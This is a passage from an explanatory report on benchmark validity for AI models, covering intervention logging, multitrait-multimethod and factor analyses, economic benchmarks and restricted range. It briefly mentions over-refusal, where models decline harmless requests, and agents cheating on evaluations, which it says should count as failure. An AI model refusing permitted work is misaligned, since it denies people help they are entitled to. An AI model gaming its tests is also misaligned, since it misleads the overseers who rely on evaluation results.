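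The evaluator should log every time a person steps in, with the reason and the minutes spent. A correction would count as a failure under this claim, but answering a reasonable question might not if the developer says so beforehand. METR's tasks contain no exchanges with people, so its time horizons don't measure whether a model asks questions when it should. Readers could also use the log to distinguish work the agent did by itself from a job like the Bun port, where the supervisor's judgement was part of the work.

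Success on long jobs also depends on recovering from mistakes. If an agent makes an error that would ruin the job in 1% of its steps and never repairs one, it completes a 100-step job only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it repairs nine out of ten of these errors, it succeeds 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely in some models, and notes that asking a model to reconsider can make it abandon a correct answer. It recommends recording both the errors a system repairs and the correct work it ruins. An evaluator could also plant a fault, such as a misleading test result, halfway through some jobs and check whether the agent finds it.

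The people who need the work should judge it without knowing whether an agent or an engineer did it. They should say whether they could use it as it is and, if not, how long it would take to fix. The evaluator should also decide in advance that cheating counts as failure and have people inspect the records of successful runs.

If the agent's work were acceptable in 60 of the 100 jobs, the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 69%, which would barely support the claim. If the whole interval lay below 50%, the developer might still be able to say that the model completes most of these jobs with 20 minutes of an engineer's help, if the log supported this.

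## Can other tests and real outcomes confirm what a benchmark measures?

An evaluator can examine a benchmark's tasks, harness and grader closely and still not know which ability its scores reflect. Comparing the scores with results on other tests and with outcomes outside testing can provide more evidence. If the benchmark measures reasoning, models that do well on it should also do well on other reasoning tests (convergent evidence), and its scores should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant evidence).

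### Two abilities in two formats

Two tests can agree simply because they share a format. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to detect this. A researcher measures each of several traits with each of several methods, then correlates all the scores.

Suppose researchers test many models on reasoning and on knowledge. They test each ability once with multiple-choice questions and once with written answers that a language model grades. In every test, 60% of the variance in scores comes from the ability, 20% from how well a model copes with the format and 20% from random error. The two abilities correlate at 0.25, and coping well with one format is unrelated to coping well with the other. The matrix is then:

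| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Reasoning, written | Knowledge, multiple choice | Knowledge, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 0.80 | | | |
| Reasoning, written | 0.60 | 0.80 | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.80 | |
| Knowledge, written | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The 0.80s are reliabilities, the correlation of each test with a repeat of itself. Tests of the same ability in different formats correlate at 0.60, well above the 0.35 (0.60 × 0.25 + 0.20) for tests of different abilities in the same format. These tests therefore seem to measure two abilities.

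Now suppose format accounts for 60% of the variance and ability for 20%. Reliability is still 0.80, but the two reasoning tests correlate at 0.20, while the multiple-choice tests of reasoning and knowledge correlate at 0.65. These tests mostly measure how well a model handles the format.

A researcher who used only multiple-choice tests could easily miss the difference, because two similar multiple-choice tests of reasoning would correlate at about 0.80 in both cases. Their agreement would therefore be weak evidence that they measure reasoning.

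### Comparing 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmark designers often describe their constructs vaguely, so the researchers sorted the benchmarks under 11 labels, such as reasoning, knowledge and bias. They dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings of the models were unreliable and compared the rankings from the other 48.

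The benchmarks hardly distinguished reasoning from knowledge. Except for summarisation, two benchmarks of the same capability ranked the models no more similarly, on average, than two benchmarks of different capabilities.

Results on individual questions were similar. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers estimated model ability in two ways, first as a single ability per model and then as a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured how often each version predicted a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised this rate by 1.1 percentage points for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark and by 1.6 points for two reasoning benchmarks, so the reasoning benchmarks differed from each other at least as much as from the knowledge benchmarks.

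The method can detect a clear difference. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it also declines harmless ones. Treating these as separate abilities improved the predictions for pairs of these benchmarks by 6.2 points, and models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal.

Despite these results, reasoning and knowledge could still be different abilities in a language model. Many questions require both, and the open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Large models may do better than small ones at almost everything, which would hide smaller differences between abilities.

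#### The effect of format

Desai and colleagues compared the effects of format and concept across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The formats were multiple-choice questions, short answers that a program matches exactly, and longer answers that a language model judges. In a regression on pairs of benchmarks, a shared format predicted similar rankings more strongly than a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When the researchers grouped the formats into judged answers and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell slightly below zero.

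This comparison is weaker than a full multitrait-multimethod matrix because format and concept overlap. All the judged benchmarks tested refusal, and only one refusal benchmark used multiple choice. That benchmark's model rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of other refusal tests, which suggests a format effect, but this is a single case.

The bias benchmarks provide better evidence, since several of them test both gender bias and racial bias. If they measured these biases well, gender bias scores from two different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and racial bias scores from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the reverse, with an average correlation 0.72 higher between different biases on the same benchmark than between the same bias on different benchmarks.

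#### A bias test that tracks reasoning

One item in BBQ, a bias benchmark, describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. The average correlation of BBQ's accuracy score was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

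The finding matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model. A higher score could mean that the model is better at noticing missing information, not that it is less biased. However, the bias benchmarks correlate weakly with each other, so even a moderate correlation between BBQ and reasoning would exceed BBQ's correlation with the other bias benchmarks.

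Some bias benchmarks could be good even if they agree poorly with one another, because bias may be a formative construct (section 2), whose parts need not correlate. In that case a company should report the parts separately, because one benchmark cannot stand in for the others.

The main results held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. But every benchmark in the study uses a single exchange with the model, so the study does not show whether tests of coding agents measure separate abilities.

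### What factor analysis adds

It is hard to interpret correlations among dozens of benchmarks one pair at a time. Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could produce the whole pattern. It extends the reflective equation in section 2:

*xᵢ* = *λᵢ₁f₁* + *λᵢ₂f₂* + … + *λᵢₖfₖ* + *eᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is a model's score on benchmark *i*, each *f* is a factor, each *λ* is a loading (how strongly that factor affects the score) and *eᵢ* is whatever is specific to the benchmark.

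If there is only one factor and the variables are standardised, the correlation between two benchmarks should be the product of their loadings. Three benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should therefore correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. If the first two correlate at 0.85, they have something else in common, and the researcher may need a second factor. Parallel analysis, a common check, keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the corresponding factor would in random data of the same size.

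Analyses of model scores usually find one strong factor. This factor may not be general ability, because anything that raises many scores together could produce it. If release date correlates at 0.7 with scores on each of two benchmarks that have nothing else in common, the two sets of scores will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Model size can have the same effect.

Adjusting for size or date does not show what the factor is, because larger and newer models may really be better at most things. For example, schoolchildren's reading and arithmetic scores both rise with age. Comparing only children of the same age removes this shared trend, but twelve-year-olds still read better than six-year-olds. Similarly, a researcher who adjusts for release date learns which abilities correlate among models of the same date, but not whether newer models are really more capable.

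### How much of the factor is model size?

The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, by Ryan Kearns, examines 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, including detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. In an ordinary factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared among the tasks. Model size explained about 47% of the variation in that factor.

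Kearns then subtracted the score that size alone would predict for each model on each task. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remains.

Kearns also proposed a statistical model in which size affects capabilities, and capabilities affect scores along an S-shaped curve. In this model the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. Kearns attributes the original dominant factor largely to size. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no adjustment for size gave nearly the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). The curve therefore seems to have removed the dominant factor, which means that its dominance depended partly on the scale of the scores.

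Kearns also ran a prediction test. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, then used these estimates and the weakest 80% of scores on the held-out task to predict the strongest 20%. These predictions had a lower error than predictions from model size alone on all 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 3.56. This is good evidence that the scores contain information about models beyond their size.

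A rival method based on principal components had an average error of 1.47, and Kearns's method beat it on 12 of the 19 tasks. That difference was not statistically significant, so the test does not establish which method estimates capabilities better.

### Do economic benchmarks measure something separate?

Some newer benchmarks use tasks modeled on paid work. GDPval, for instance, gives models professional tasks and compares their results in pairs. Companies might reasonably use such a benchmark to choose a model, but it adds little if its scores can be predicted from other tests.

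Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested this with a leaderboard from the company Artificial Analysis. The main analysis covers 12 benchmarks, four of them economic, and 96 configurations with scores on all 12. A configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times. Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis, and one hypothesis had two parts:

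| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of common variance | Met: 74.5% |
| Release date tracks this factor | *R*² of at least 0.30 | Met: 0.505 |
| Adjusting for date weakens it | Share falls by at least 15 points | Not met: 14.9 points |
| Economic benchmarks have their own factor | A separate factor remains after adjusting for date | Not met |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | 95% interval for the error reduction excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Met with linear methods: 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) |

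The 14.9-point fall was 0.1 points short of the threshold, but its interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the data are too imprecise to show how much of the factor is due to the date. The original plan also called for one row per model. Under that rule, the fall was 24.1 points, which would have met the threshold. Zhu reports this but keeps the verdict from the main analysis.

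The lack of a separate economic factor is a clearer result. The first factor accounted for as much variation as 9.53 average benchmarks. The second accounted for only 0.91, while random data could produce up to 1.57. When Zhu extracted three factors, the economic benchmarks grouped together. But the three factors correlated strongly, and there was no good reason to keep more than one in this sample.

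#### The prediction test

Zhu also hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. Predictions from their plain average explained about 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and predictions from three factors explained about 81%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, or roughly 16%.

This is compatible with finding no economic factor, because small differences between benchmarks can improve a prediction without being large enough to count as a factor in a sample of 96. The three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better on average, so the improvement was not specific to economic benchmarks. The result therefore suggests that a single average loses some information, not that economic ability is a separate capability.

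The evidence is weaker than the interval suggests because it depends on the prediction method. Zhu's two linear methods predicted better with the three factors than with the plain average. Two methods based on decision trees, which predict by repeatedly splitting the data into groups, did better with the plain average, and the difference was much larger. Using the three factors instead raised their errors by 0.23 and 0.18. The linear methods predicted the scores more accurately, which is a good reason to trust them more. But the plan had not specified which method would decide the question, and the interval covers only the chosen one.

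Some of the hidden benchmarks were also closely related to benchmarks used as predictors. For example, Terminal-Bench Hard helped predict another version of Terminal-Bench. A stricter test would hide all the economic benchmarks and those closely related to them at once. Zhu did not run that test, so these results don't show how well academic benchmarks alone predict economic ones.

### What a single index can support

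Zhu's results give some support to single-number summaries such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (section 5), because the average of 11 benchmarks predicted the twelfth fairly well. Zhu did not test Epoch's index itself, which uses different data and a different method.

An index is most useful for comparing models that are far apart, because the stronger one will probably do better on most benchmarks in the same family. The unexplained 23% of variance matters more when two models are close. If scores on a new benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical prediction error is 15 × √0.23 ≈ 7 points. A buyer choosing between two leading models could easily find that the one with the lower index is better at the buyer's task.

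An index and many things people might compare it with, such as AI companies' revenue, rise over time, so a high correlation between them is weak evidence that the index measures a useful ability. In Zhu's data, release timing and model scale alone explained about 46% of the variance in economic scores. To show that an index adds information, an evaluator should check that it predicts outcomes better than release date does, preferably among models released within the same few months.

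Even a very accurate index would not show why a model succeeds. The factor behind the index could combine better reasoning, more training data and more practice with common test formats.

### Predicting outcomes outside the tests

All the comparisons so far are between tests, so a weakness the tests share could affect every comparison. Predictive evidence comes from checking whether scores predict a separately measured criterion. The maintainers' verdicts on patches in METR's study (section 7) are such a criterion. GDPval is itself a benchmark, however closely it resembles paid work, so its scores don't qualify.

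Predictive studies of AI models tend to have small samples, because few models are worth testing in real use. With ten models and a correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.92. Treating several settings of one model as separate models would make the interval look narrower without adding much information.

#### Restricted range

A benchmark's correlation with an outcome, like its correlation with a construct (section 3), can be much lower among the leading models than across all models. Suppose that, across several years of models, benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, maintainers' acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two correlate at 0.8. Each extra benchmark point then predicts an acceptance rate 0.4 points higher, and the predictions have a typical error of 6 points.

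A company considers only the leading models, whose benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. Even if the relationship between score and outcome is exactly the same, the correlation among these models is only

(0.4 × 5) / √((0.4 × 5)² + 6²) ≈ 0.32

Researchers call this restricted range, and it can produce a low correlation even when the benchmark still works. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a model that scores 40 points higher than another will also have the higher acceptance rate about 97% of the time. With a 5-point lead, the figure is about 59%, not much better than chance.

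The problem is worse if companies deploy only high-scoring models, because nobody then observes how the others would have done. Universities have the same difficulty checking whether an admission test predicts grades, since they have grades only for the students they admitted. An evaluator could include some lower-scoring models in a trial if people review the work. The evaluator should report both the correlation and how much the outcome changes with each benchmark point.

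### More code, fewer extra releases

Economic data can show whether people benefit from AI in practice, but they may measure something different from a model's capability. Suppose a group of developers adopts an AI agent, and their coding activity then rises by 180%, but their software releases rise by only 30% and total downloads stay the same.

These measures bear on three claims that people often run together:

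| Claim | Suitable measure | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can do the work | Share of jobs that it completes to an agreed standard | The harness, the choice of jobs and flaws in grading |
| People get more done with it | Finished work per hour, with and without AI | Time spent on review, experience and the choice of projects |
| The market gets more of what it wants | Downloads, sales or prices | Demand, competition and marketing |

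Coding activity measures work in progress rather than finished work. In this example, activity is 2.8 times as high as before and releases are 1.3 times as high, so each release involves about 2.2 times as much activity. Some of that activity might have improved the software and some might have gone into code that nobody needed, but these two figures can't show how much went to each.

Releases may also rise more slowly than coding because people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and coordinate with others. If these steps take as long as before, they limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law, section 8). A capable agent could therefore have little effect on releases, while a less capable one could have a large effect if it took over a task that had been delaying everyone.

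Downloads are an even less direct measure of capability. In the example, the average release has 23% fewer downloads than before. This would not show that the agent had written bad code, because although the new software might be worse, it might also serve fewer people, or users might have no time to try more programs.

Outcomes like these can be evidence about a benchmark only if an evaluator connects them to the scores of particular models. One way is to randomly assign developers to models with different scores, keep the harness the same and compare how much accepted work they finish. If developers consistently finished more with the higher-scoring models, that would be predictive evidence for using the benchmark to support a claim about productivity.

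Such a trial would be expensive. Suppose developers' output has a standard deviation equal to 50% of the average, and the better model raises output by 5%. The evaluator would need roughly 16 × (50 / 5)² = 1,600 developers with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring every developer's output before the trial could reduce that number, but a benchmark would still be far cheaper, so it makes sense to use benchmarks for frequent comparisons and save trials for high-stakes claims.

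### When the ranking is enough

Some decisions require only a ranking. A researcher choosing between two training methods may not care exactly how many errors each one makes, as long as the method that does better on the benchmark also does better elsewhere.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks can rank models reliably even when their scores do not transfer. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress despite their flaws.

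In 2012, an eight-layer neural network beat other programs by a wide margin at classifying ImageNet's photographs. Quanta Magazine credits this result with starting the deep learning revolution. Later models made more errors on new photographs than on ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed (section 4). People could therefore use the benchmark to find better methods even though its error rates were misleading.

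As with flawed tasks (section 7), the ranking of models can change if some models' scores drop more than others' on the new test, for instance because those models had memorised more of the old answers.

A benchmark ranking is less certain to hold on new tests for language models than for ImageNet models. Researchers usually trained ImageNet models on the same photographs, so the models had similar preparation for the test. Developers of language models choose their own training data, and some may include much more material that resembles a particular benchmark. Agents can also differ in how well they suit a harness. A ranking of agents therefore needs its own check on new tasks and with another reasonable harness.

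Desai and colleagues found a small example of rankings that changed with the test settings. They compared some of their results with those from HELM, an earlier evaluation project that had tested three of the same models. The rankings correlated at 0.74 on average across ten benchmarks, but at 0.25 across four others that accepted only exactly matching answers. The researchers think the difference arose because HELM's prompts included example answers and theirs did not. These figures are rough because they cover only three models, but they are a reason to check a ranking under different prompts before relying on it.

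Even a perfectly stable ranking leaves several kinds of claim unsupported:

- **A standard of performance.** The best of five homework helpers may still answer too many questions wrongly. The claim that an agent repairs at least half of confirmed bugs needs a success rate, not a rank.
- **The size of a difference.** First and second place could be half a point apart or 30 points apart. A buyer needs to know the gap to decide whether the better model is worth a higher price.
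- **Progress over time.** If every model improves by the same amount, the order does not change at all. If none improves, one of them is still first.
- **A different capability.** A reliable order on contest problems does not establish the order on maintaining old software.
- **Safety in use.** The safest model in a comparison may still be too dangerous for a hospital or a power station.
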